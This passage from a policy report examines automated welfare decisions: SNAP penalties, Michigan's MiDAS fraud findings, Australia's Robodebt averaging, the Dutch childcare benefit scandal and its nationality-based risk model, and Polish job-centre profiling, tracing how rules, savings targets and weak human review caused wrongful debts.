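People disagree about why participation fell. Congress intended part of the fall, since the law also tightened eligibility and the House committee counts the emphasis on work among its achievements. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cuts, argues in *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* that the stricter rules cannot explain all of it. It points out that the losses far exceed the Congressional Budget Office's forecast and seem to include many children,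 older people and people with disabilities, whom the new restrictions were not supposed to affect. It blames the approaching charge, which gives states a reason to ask for more proof.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. People also leave SNAP when they find work, and some may stay away because they have heard that the rules are stricter and assume they no longer qualify. Researchers could test whether the cost shift is driving people off the programme by checking whether caseloads have fallen further in states facing a large bill than in the five whose error rates have stayed below 6 percent for years, after allowing for jobs and the new eligibility rules. Software cannot account for much of the fall so far, since Michigan's tool had made only 17,500 reviews in its first three months and West Virginia's is not yet fully running. If the mandate has already cut the rolls, it has done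 so mainly through caseworkers and paperwork, and the tools would speed up a process that was already under way.

Congress may now postpone the charge. Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026) reported that the Senate Agriculture Committee rejected a farm bill in August 2026 in a partisan split over the issue. On December 3 the *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026), from the National Governors Association and eight other groups of state and local officials, asked congressional leaders for a delay. Three days later the leaders of both parties on the House and Senate agriculture committees released a compromise that would delay the charge by two years, to fiscal 2030. Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026) reported that Republicans had earlier offered a one-year delay and agreed to two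 years after the November midterm elections.

The bill, the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026*, has yet to pass either chamber. Senate leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding package due by December 11, while some conservative House members objected to the delay. The bill also includes a report on all identified payment errors and a "staffing flexibility demonstration project", which appears to be a trial in place of the House's broader permission for contractors.

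Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, said that the bill gives states two years to bring their error rates down, but they may have less time. Under present law, the charge depends on the error rate three years earlier. If that lag stays in place, the charge for fiscal 2030 will depend on the rate for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Reviewers will sample decisions that caseworkers are making now, while the federal government contributes less to their salaries and, in a growing number of states, a program reads the file before they do.

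## Automated debt notices in Michigan and Australia

More than a decade before Michigan bought software to screen food assistance files, it gave a computer a much larger role in unemployment fraud cases. From October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud, rule on the accusations and begin collecting the money, often without any staff member opening the file. In July 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services started a similar scheme, later known as Robodebt, for welfare recipients it suspected of under-reporting their wages. Both systems used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, not machine learning. They assumed that people earn evenly over time, and people who could not disprove a debt were left owing it.

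### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

MiDAS first searched claimants' records for discrepancies. Many false alarms came from income spreading, a rule that treats pay as if the worker had earned it evenly over a period. If a roofer earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other eight, the employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over thirteen weeks, that is $500 a week, so the roofer's truthful reports of no earnings in the last eight weeks look false.

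According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard a lawsuit by some of the people accused, the program then flagged the claimant, sent a questionnaire and used logic trees (chains of fixed if/then rules) to decide the case. It then began collection, which included intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

The questionnaire was the claimant's one chance to change the result before the finding. It offered multiple-choice answers online and did not explain why the program suspected the person, according to the background in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The roofer would have had to guess that the trouble lay in how the computer had divided up his pay. If he did not return the form, the program recorded fraud, although failing to reply is poor evidence that a person intended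 to mislead. Certain answers also led to a fraud finding, as the same court noted in a later ruling in the dispute, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

A fraud finding stopped benefits at once and brought a 400 percent penalty, which the Associated Press (2017) reported was set by state law. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the finding became final and the file went to the collections team. Both chances to object depended on seeing a message from an agency that many people had stopped dealing with when they found work.

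Staff still worked with the system, but mostly after it had made its decision. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no part in deciding whether a claim was fraudulent and no power to stop collection. Her staff told claimants who phoned about the fraud finding to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its 800 numbers. The agency director's name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by", so someone was formally responsible for each finding, although no person had made it.

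### What the state found when it checked

The agency switched off automatic findings around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. By then the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The state re-examined 22,427 cases decided by computer alone and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 percent), according to the union newspaper Michigan Building Trades (2017).

The 93 percent error rate covers fewer than half of the flagged cases, though people often quote it as the rate for the whole system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 others. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published that May, it announced that it had reversed about 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed so far that year and confirmed the rest. If that rate held for all 28,000, the state reversed roughly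 34,000 of 50,000 findings overall, or about two thirds, somewhat below the 40,000 people that news reports usually mention. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

The second batch consisted of findings in which MiDAS had only some involvement, according to MIRS News Service, which covers the state capitol. The difference between 93 and 47.5 percent suggests that human checks reduced errors, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, the cases that reached staff may have been those in which the claimant had replied. Nearly half of the findings were still wrong when people took part, so putting a person somewhere in the process was not enough to prevent frequent errors.

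### The Bauserman case and the federal ban

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he had been ineligible, had intentionally misled it and owed $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he protested on time through the agency's website. The state's hearings office received the protest and sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund while the dispute was still open. At the end of September it reviewed his submission, declared its findings "null and void" and later returned the money. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, missed his notices because the agency had sent them to an online account he no longer used. The agency billed him for more than $8,000 and took his tax refunds before reversing its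 decision.

Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the courts took nearly seven years to decide whether he could. The agency argued that the claims were filed too late and that state law already offered other remedies. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit ran from the day the agency took a person's property, so Bauserman's and Broe's claims were on time but a third plaintiff's was not. In July 2022 it ruled, by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional right to due process, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. Justice Viviano objected in dissent that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The ruling let the claim proceed and sent the case back to the lower court. It mainly affects agencies' costs, because they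 may still face a suit for damages after refunding the money.

The federal government objected to automating fraud findings. In September 2015 a Department of Labor administrator warned the agency that every fraud finding needed a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that the agency had broken federal rules. The department's 2021 ban on automated findings applies to every state, so directors can no longer argue that federal rules contain no such limit.

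The 2015 warning calls for an investigation as well as a person's signature, so a ban on automated findings protects claimants only if staff have time to investigate.

### Why Michigan automated so much

According to the Sixth Circuit's 2023 account, the agency asked its contractors for software that would decide as many parts of the claims process as possible. This was an efficiency goal, but one that managers had set for a computer project. The evidence that money drove the automation is less direct. MIRS reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Fraud findings clearly brought in money, but the fund's growth does not prove that anyone designed the system to fill it.

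Steve Gray, a claimants' lawyer who exposed the false accusations and later ran the agency, thought the harshness was deliberate. The share of jobless people in Michigan who qualified for benefits fell from 40 percent to 27 percent in 2019, and Gray told Bridge Michigan that this was "baked into the system". But the legislature had restricted eligibility two years before MiDAS started, so the software cannot account for the whole fall.

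Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and wanted findings to rest on "competent material and substantial evidence". He said his recommendations went unheeded, though the court could not tell whether he had made them to Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffet-Massey testified that she had been unaware of any problems with the system. Michigan has since awarded Deloitte, a consulting firm, a $78 million contract to replace the system.

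### How averaging produced a false debt in Australia

Australian benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported to Centrelink, the agency that paid the benefits on the department's behalf. The tax office held annual totals. Robodebt divided each person's annual total evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated any excess as undeclared income.

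Take a casual worker who has work in ten of the year's 26 fortnights and earns $1,300 in each, or $13,000 in all. Suppose, with invented round figures, that the benefit is $540 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (All Australian sums here are in Australian dollars.)

| Per fortnight | The 10 fortnights with work | The 16 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, correctly reported | $1,300 | $0 |
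| Benefit correctly paid | $0 | $540 |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $340 | $340 |
| Debt that the scheme raises | $0 | $200 |

The worker owes nothing but receives a bill for 16 × $200, or $3,200. By the same arithmetic, the government underpaid her by $3,400 in the ten fortnights when she worked. But the method described in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's inquiry into the conduct of officials and a minister, identified only fortnights in which averaged income was higher than reported income.

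Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits did not have one. In 2014, about 53 percent of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to an article in Austaxpolicy that draws on an expert report to the later public inquiry.

In theory, the worker could contest the debt. The first letter said that the tax office's information differed from hers and gave her a deadline to confirm or correct it. If she sent nothing, or too little, the system treated the average as correct and issued a debt. The reviews reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so she might need payslips from an employer that had long since closed. If she did not pay, the government could take her tax refund or money from her bank account, and it also used private debt collectors.

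Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that internal lawyers seemed to have assumed that when averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income, which would justify a penalty. The commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage that the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

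### The savings in the budget

The scheme originated in the Department of Human Services, which set out its main features in a minute of June 2014. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that the law was based on what a person actually earned each fortnight and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff there advised that debts calculated this way could be wrong. The Law Society Journal reports that the royal commission found no evidence that Human Services received the legal advice at the time.

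The objection did reach ministers in February 2015, when officials sent them a paper that proposed the scheme and noted that the Department of Social Services thought the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the paper on 20 February. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet had changed. It stated that no legislation was required and that the new approach would not alter how the department assessed income, and it did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

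The May 2015 budget estimated that the wider package would save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the measure that became Robodebt. The February paper had linked averaging and an online process to 866,857 reviews and savings of about $1 billion, or around $1,150 per review. Compliance officers could not have carried out that many reviews case by case at a similar cost, and the royal commission found that removing officers from most cases was critical to the predicted savings. The savings also depended on averaging, which gave the department a figure to demand even when the recipient sent no evidence and nobody had looked for any.

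The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes at length the commission's account of the atmosphere in which officials worked. In January 2015, Morrison called himself a "welfare cop on the beat" and linked his portfolio to balancing the budget. Senior officials knew what he wanted, and the commission described a "pervasive sense of pressure" passed down through management.

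### The checks that failed after 2016

By the end of 2016 critics were publicly calling the debts inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the department resumed it. The commission later found that the Department of Social Services had obtained that report by deception.

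By 30 May 2017 Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, had ruled about 29 times that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. Each ruling applied only to that claimant's case. The government did not appeal to a court, where a judge could have settled the question for everyone, and it kept sending the letters without changing the scheme.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November, and eight days later the government accepted in a test case, *Amato*, that the debt was invalid. It then stopped raising debts based on averages alone and in 2020 promised refunds.

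The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, obtained internal documents that changed the legal case over the scheme. In 2021 Justice Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he approved a $112 million settlement. After the commission published its report, group members sought to reopen the case on the ground that officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. He did not have to decide whether anyone had committed misfeasance, meaning a knowing or reckless abuse of public office, but he thought the case for it was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the scheme continued even though its problems were apparent.

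People from whom the government recovered a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed $1,750 without further proof, or ask for an individual assessment. Those who never paid can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. About 116,000 people have registered. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the false debt contributed to the death.

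The scheme lost money. The commission put the total cost at $971 million and the net cost at $565 million, according to estimates that the minister Bill Shorten read out at a press conference (Australian Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). These estimates imply savings of about $406 million. The New Daily (2026) gives a cost of more than $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. That figure overstates the cost to the budget because the government was never entitled to the cancelled debts.

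### How much the savings target explains

The savings target is a good explanation for the scheme's size. If compliance officers had stayed on the cases, the department would have had to cut either the number of reviews or the forecast. The target also helps explain why nobody wanted to reopen the question of averaging in 2017, because dropping it would have meant admitting that much of the expected money did not exist. This second point is an inference, but it fits the commission's remark, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), about officials obliging ministers "on a quest for savings".

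Savings targets are less convincing as an explanation of where the idea came from. The Australian department had sketched the scheme by June 2014, six months before Morrison became the responsible minister and nearly a year before the budget put a value on it. Michigan's agency arrived at much the same design because it wanted to automate as much as it could. Governments can therefore produce such a system without a savings target, though a target can make it very large and hard to stop.

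The hardship came from the rule's inaccuracy, while its unlawfulness explains why the government had to return the money. If Parliament had passed a law in 2015 allowing averaging, the casual worker in the example would have owed the same $3,200, and no court could have cancelled the debt as unlawful. The legal advice mattered because following it would have required ministers to put a bill before Parliament and defend averaging in public. Leaving the advice out of the Cabinet proposal let them avoid that debate.

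Software faults explain more of what went wrong in Michigan than in Australia, where the program did the calculations it was built to do. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a *Detroit Free Press* report carried by Government Technology, describes agency records that point to a fault in importing data into the $47 million system. As a result, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. Even with that fault repaired, the program would still have treated an unreturned form as fraud. If MiDAS had only made suggestions, the faulty data would have wasted caseworkers' time, but instead people lost their tax refunds.

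The most serious rival explanation is the conduct of senior officials. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they prepared the 2015 proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people referred to it, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services. The royal commission had been harsher on Morrison, finding that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The two findings are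 compatible, since a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt.

Deception explains how the proposal got past the Cabinet and the Ombudsman, the two bodies best placed to stop it, and so why the harm lasted four years. The savings target helps explain the deception, because the lawful version of the scheme would not have produced the money, which gave officials something to hide. The target does not excuse what they did, since many departments face savings targets and do not mislead the Ombudsman. Most likely, the target determined the scale of the scheme and led to the removal of the officers, and the deception kept the remaining checks from working.

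### Australia's planned law on automated decisions

The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language where they use automated decisions, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested a body to audit automated systems for fairness and usability. It separately recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include the legal advice.

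In November 2023 the government accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 of the royal commission's numbered recommendations, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the Department of Human Services. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman were in place. The royal commission had asked the government only to "consider" a law on automated decisions, a recommendation the government could accept without introducing a bill.

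A right of review would probably have changed little on its own. Robodebt letters already mentioned one, and it was of little use to people who could not find old payslips. Publishing the rules might have helped more, because anyone who had worked casual shifts could have seen the error in dividing a year's pay by 26. The recommended framework would still allow a computer to issue a debt with no official involved, which the US Department of Labor has forbidden in unemployment insurance.

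## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Unlike Robodebt, which took officials out of most cases, the Dutch childcare benefit system kept them reviewing files, asking parents for documents and issuing demands for repayment. The tax authorities still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. A self-learning risk model chose some of the files, and it unlawfully used applicants' nationality. But before the model existed, the agency and the courts had already taken away almost all of officials' power to be lenient when they found a mistake in a file.

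### A benefit without a hardship clause

The childcare allowance dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The state pays up to 96 percent of the cost for low-income families and a third for high-income families. Parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution. The Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration (the benefits office) pays the allowance in advance and works out the correct amount after the year ends. In its early years, the office had such poor computer systems that it sometimes checked a claim five years after awarding it, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

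In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let the office depart from the standard rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that an office with so many benefits to pay should work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt its work. Parliament considered adding the clause but dropped the idea and passed the act under pressure to start the new system quickly. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed hardship clauses for this kind of mass process in 2002.

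### How a small error cost a whole year's allowance

The act did not require parents who broke one condition to lose their whole allowance. In 2009 the benefits office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero for parents who had not paid their personal contribution. He called that option "arguable", but said the office could set a lower amount and should judge each case on its merits. The office chose zero because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and later did the same for administrative errors such as a missing signature.

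Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and a family pays its provider €1,000 less than it should. The table uses these invented figures for two families.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cost that the state pays | 90% | One third |
| Allowance received | €13,500 | €5,000 |
| Repayment under "all or nothing" | €13,500 | €5,000 |
| Repayment if the allowance follows the costs actually paid | €900 | €333 |

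The poorer family owes more because it received more, and it has already passed the money on to the childcare provider.

The Council of State advises on bills and also houses the highest court for these disputes. In July 2011 its judges ruled that a contract without the hourly price, the number of hours and the duration gave no right to an allowance. In December 2012 they upheld a decision to reclaim the full allowance from a parent who had not proved that he had paid all the costs.

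After the December ruling, Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, dropped his plan to make parents at a provider called De Appelbloesem pay only their missing contributions. His officials advised him that the law left no choice, and he agreed to reclaim everything. But officials had themselves chosen this strict reading of the law in 2009, and the ruling made it binding after the office went to court to have it confirmed.

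Some officials were uneasy, and in late 2014 the tax administration proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Officials at the social affairs ministry, which set the policy, did not want a change, and neither minister pursued the proposal. In June 2016 the judges stated explicitly that the office could not consider the costs a parent had paid or the parent's personal circumstances.

On 23 October 2019 the court reversed itself, although the act had not changed. It now held that the office could base the allowance on the costs a parent had paid, and that the harm from a decision must not be out of proportion to its purpose. The office had defended the old rule as a deterrent, arguing that a parent who risked only a correction might as well overstate the costs and hope nobody checked. The judges accepted that deterrence mattered, but not that it justified refusing the whole allowance.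 Dutch law already provided for fines, which would also deter deliberate overstatement.

The new reading of the act matched the advice the State Advocate had given ten years earlier. The act had always allowed officials discretion, but during those ten years neither the office nor the court let them use it.

### When staff called a debt malicious

A family that could not repay its debt at once could ask for a personal repayment plan, with instalments that depended on its finances. After two years it no longer had to make payments, but the office could deduct the balance from its benefits and tax refunds for another three years. The office refused such plans to anyone it thought guilty of malice or gross negligence. These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which came to €562.50 a month for the low-income family in the example. If they fell behind, the office could seize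 their car or force the sale of their home.

The office applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later random check suggested that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. This means that staff had rarely made the individual judgment that the label implied. It does not mean that 94 percent of the people had acted in good faith, because the figure includes cases in which staff had failed to record a proper reason or give it to the parents.

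An official memo of February 2016 proposed clearing 7,000 requests for repayment plans by treating anyone who had to repay more than €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent, without verification. The committee could not establish what became of the proposal, though a 2019 memo refers to a financial threshold in use. Under caseload pressure, officials were at least prepared to replace a judgment about a person's intentions with a single number, even without an algorithm.

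### The €25 million that had to come back

The 2010 coalition agreement imposed large cuts on the tax administration, to be achieved mainly through efficiency. In the spring of 2013, the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare allowances. The gang had not claimed childcare allowance, but Weekers told staff at the benefits office that enough was enough, and a drive against fraud in all benefits followed.

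By the end of that summer the finance ministry had drawn up what officials called a business case. The benefits office would receive €25 million a year for extra checks, €16.5 million of it from the childcare budget, and would have to earn the money back each year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. The money paid for about 100 posts from April 2014, and managers ran the office on this basis until 2019.

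Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure this created. Weekers thought a business case was acceptable as long as nobody treated it as a target. Gerard Blankestijn, then director of the benefits office, said that the proceeds came from ordinary corrections, such as claims by people who did not live in the Netherlands. He also said that the ministries wanted their money back and that he reported on this regularly. His successor, Agaath Cleyndert, gave the clearest evidence. On her second day, in December 2018, she had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks because the office had moved the staff who should have handled them to checks that would complete the business case. The target therefore delayed the reviews in which officials might have found mistakes.

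The strict reading of the law also made the target easier to meet. The office could recover €25 million from about 1,850 families like the low-income one in the example, whereas under the proportionate rule it would have needed about 28,000. The actual calculation was less simple because refused applications also counted towards the target, but nobody who had to earn the money back had a financial reason to ask for a milder rule. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry, found that budget cuts had led agencies to use business cases, and that the proceeds encouraged them to look for fraud even where none existed. Prime minister Mark Rutte told the 2020 committee that hard targets were unwise, but the cabinet's anti-fraud committee, which he chaired, had confirmed in 2013 that new measures should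 rest on business cases.

### Stopping payments to whole groups

In 2013 the tax administration also set up a team, the CAF, to find people who organised fraud, such as the owners of bogus childminding agencies. When the CAF suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop the allowance of all the agency's customers and then demand a long list of documents from each. Managers assumed, without data, that about 80 percent of the people in such groups were in the wrong and 20 percent were innocent, and they accepted the consequences for the innocent.

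The best-known case, CAF 11, concerned an agency called Dadim. On 10 April 2014 the office decided to stop payments to around 302 parents. The team did not inspect Dadim's records until late May, and the investigators then found no evidence of fraud. By December 2019 the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents it counted as victims in that case.

People chose these groups, usually after a tip and sometimes by nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authorities looked into all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants after an alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality.

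### What the risk model did

The benefits office began using its risk classification model in 2013. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest account of the model. Training on examples of correct and incorrect applications produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. The points added up to a score between 0 and 1, and an application reached a high score only if several indicators raised its score.

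The model scored every application made in a month, and staff manually reviewed the 100 with the highest scores. In another statement, the office said that staff in principle reviewed every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below it. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the score, but never by enough to cause a review on its own. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013. The authority could confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018, when the office removed it because it no longer helped to predict errors.

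Nationality has some legal relevance, because foreign parents can claim only if they live in the country lawfully. But the scorecards had no indicator for lawful residence, so a foreign mother with a valid permit scored the same on this point as someone without one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The government objected to Amnesty that asking only whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since the answer raised some people's scores only because they were foreign. The model did not use second nationalities, contrary to a common assumption. It counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. In November 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the tax office's handling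 of nationality data, according to the trade magazine Computable.

The reviewing official received the application without an explanation of why the model had selected it. The official could look through the data the parent had entered, contact the parent, or hold back the new payment and ask for evidence. Amnesty says that selection immediately suspended payments, while the data protection authority says only that it could lead to a delay.

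An official who wasn't told why a file had been selected knew only that something might be wrong and had to check everything. In this scheme a full check was quite likely to find a fault. When the social affairs ministry began a project on childminding agencies in 2014, it already knew that about 80 percent of them had no timesheets. An official could therefore find a real paperwork error in a file that the model had picked partly because the applicant was foreign, and the error would make the selection look justified.

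The arrangement formally kept a human in the loop. The official could approve an application but could not judge whether the model had flagged it for a good reason, or notice that the model treated foreigners differently. The strict rule may also have affected what the model learned. If the model's examples of incorrect applications included families who had lost their whole benefit over a signature, it would have learned to flag people who struggle with forms. In February 2014 managers decided to add the CAF team's files to the sources for selecting risky cases, though it is unclear whether the model was ever trained on them.

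### Which part did most of the harm

Amnesty's study is mainly about the model, but it does not attribute all the harm to it. The 2020 committee could not assess how much of the harm the model caused, because risk profiles were outside its remit. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent about 7,200 files to staff from 2013 to 2018. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if every selection had led to an injustice, the model would account for roughly a sixth of these cases. The share could be larger if many more applications scored above 0.8, and smaller if most reviews led to no injustice.

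The strict legal reading did more damage than the model, since it determined the size of the debts. Parents at De Appelbloesem faced full repayment before the model existed. If the office had followed the State Advocate's advice, a foreign parent whom the model wrongly selected would still have suffered discrimination and perhaps a late payment, but her debt in the example above would have been €900 instead of €13,500. The malice label was the next most important factor, because it turned a large debt into years on a minimum income.

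The effects of the recovery target are harder to separate from the politics around it. The target cannot have caused the strict reading, which the office adopted in 2009, or the practice of stopping payments to whole groups, which also began before 2013. Ministers, members of parliament and journalists were demanding a hard line on fraud at the time, and some of the extra checks would probably have happened without a target. The target's most visible effects were that it helped keep these practices going and took staff away from objections.

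The 2024 inquiry blamed all three branches of government. Parliament passed flawed laws and failed to repair them, the agencies acted unlawfully, and the courts did not protect people. This account fits the evidence better than the common description of an algorithm scandal. Using the model was still a separate wrong, because it treated people as suspicious for not being Dutch.

### What officials may do now

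The cabinet ended the "all or nothing" approach by decree in December 2019. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits act and required the office to consider whether a decision's consequences would be disproportionate. The government also promised victims at least €30,000 each. In December 2022 it opened a public algorithm register, in which agencies describe the systems they use. An honest entry for the risk model would have let journalists and lawyers learn about the citizenship indicator years earlier, but officials could not have used it to find out why they had been given a particular file.

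The 2024 inquiry warned, under the heading "It could happen again tomorrow", that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place. It recommended giving citizens a right to personal contact with the government and abolishing the benefits system.

Whether staff now use their discretion matters on a large scale, because the system covers 8.3 million benefits for more than six million households this year, according to a July 2026 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The benefits office has since become a separate agency, Dienst Toeslagen. Its annual plan, *Jaarplan 2026*, explains that the agency handles the many exceptions to the rules by treating cases individually, but can often do so only afterwards. Staff therefore use their discretion, but often too late to spare a family the demand for repayment. A good test of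 the reforms would be how many families receive an exception before a demand goes out and how many only after they object.

Dienst Toeslagen's annual report, *Jaarrapportage 2025* (2026), welcomes the new coalition agreement's promise to give such agencies more room for individual treatment, which suggests that its managers think they have too little now. The agency's *Stand van de uitvoering 2026*, a review of problems in carrying out the benefits, notes that incomplete data about a home can delay an application by months. An official who spends those months establishing basic facts has less time to consider whether a family deserves an exception. The agency also uses AI, and its information plan for 2026 to 2028 promises to do so within the law and under a framework for transparency and fairness.

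The government plans to abolish the childcare allowance from 2029 and fund childcare differently. Ministers worked on an earlier replacement from 2014 until they dropped it in 2018. The 2020 committee criticised them for doing nothing during those years for parents already in debt.

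## Job-centre profiling in Poland and Austria

Job-centre staff in Poland and Austria were in a stronger position than the Dutch officials, who had to check files without knowing why the risk model had picked them. Software sorted unemployed people into three groups, but a clerk spoke to each person, saw the result and could change it. Poland ran its system from 2014 to 2019. Austria began a pilot in late 2018 and planned to make its system compulsory in 2021, but never did. The Polish program added up points under fixed rules and the Austrian one used regression, a standard statistical method, so neither used modern AI.

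### Points for the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Poland amended its employment law so that job centres gave each unemployed person a profile, which determined what help that person could apply for. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the questionnaire behind the profiles, the justification was that profiling would make spending "rational" and "efficient".

The clerk interviewed the person and entered the answers on a computer. In a 2018 article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, Niklas counted 8 pieces of information from the person's registration and 15 from the interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick each answer from a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 answers. According to the human rights report series GISWatch, each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and the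 total determined the person's profile.

Suppose a man in a village looks after his mother, has no car and left school at sixteen. All of these keep him out of work, but the clerk can enter only one as the main obstacle. If the answers are worth different numbers of points, the clerk's choice may decide what help he gets.

| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I: ready for work | 2% | Mostly job offers and advice |
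| II: needs support | 65% | The full range, including training and subsidised work |
| III: far from the labour market | 33% | A few special schemes, and no access to most programmes |

So few people were in the first profile that the tool in effect divided the unemployed into the roughly two thirds who could apply for the main programmes and the third who could not. This is a crude way to target money, since it leaves most people in one large group and denies the rest nearly all support. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, add that people had no right to appeal against their profile. Many did not know what the interview was for, so they could hardly argue with the result. The main protection for someone in the wrong profile was the clerk's power to change it.

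### How often Polish clerks changed a profile

The Panoptykon Foundation (2016), a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It found that clerks changed well under 1 percent of profiles, reportedly because they lacked the time to go into the details and feared having to justify a change.

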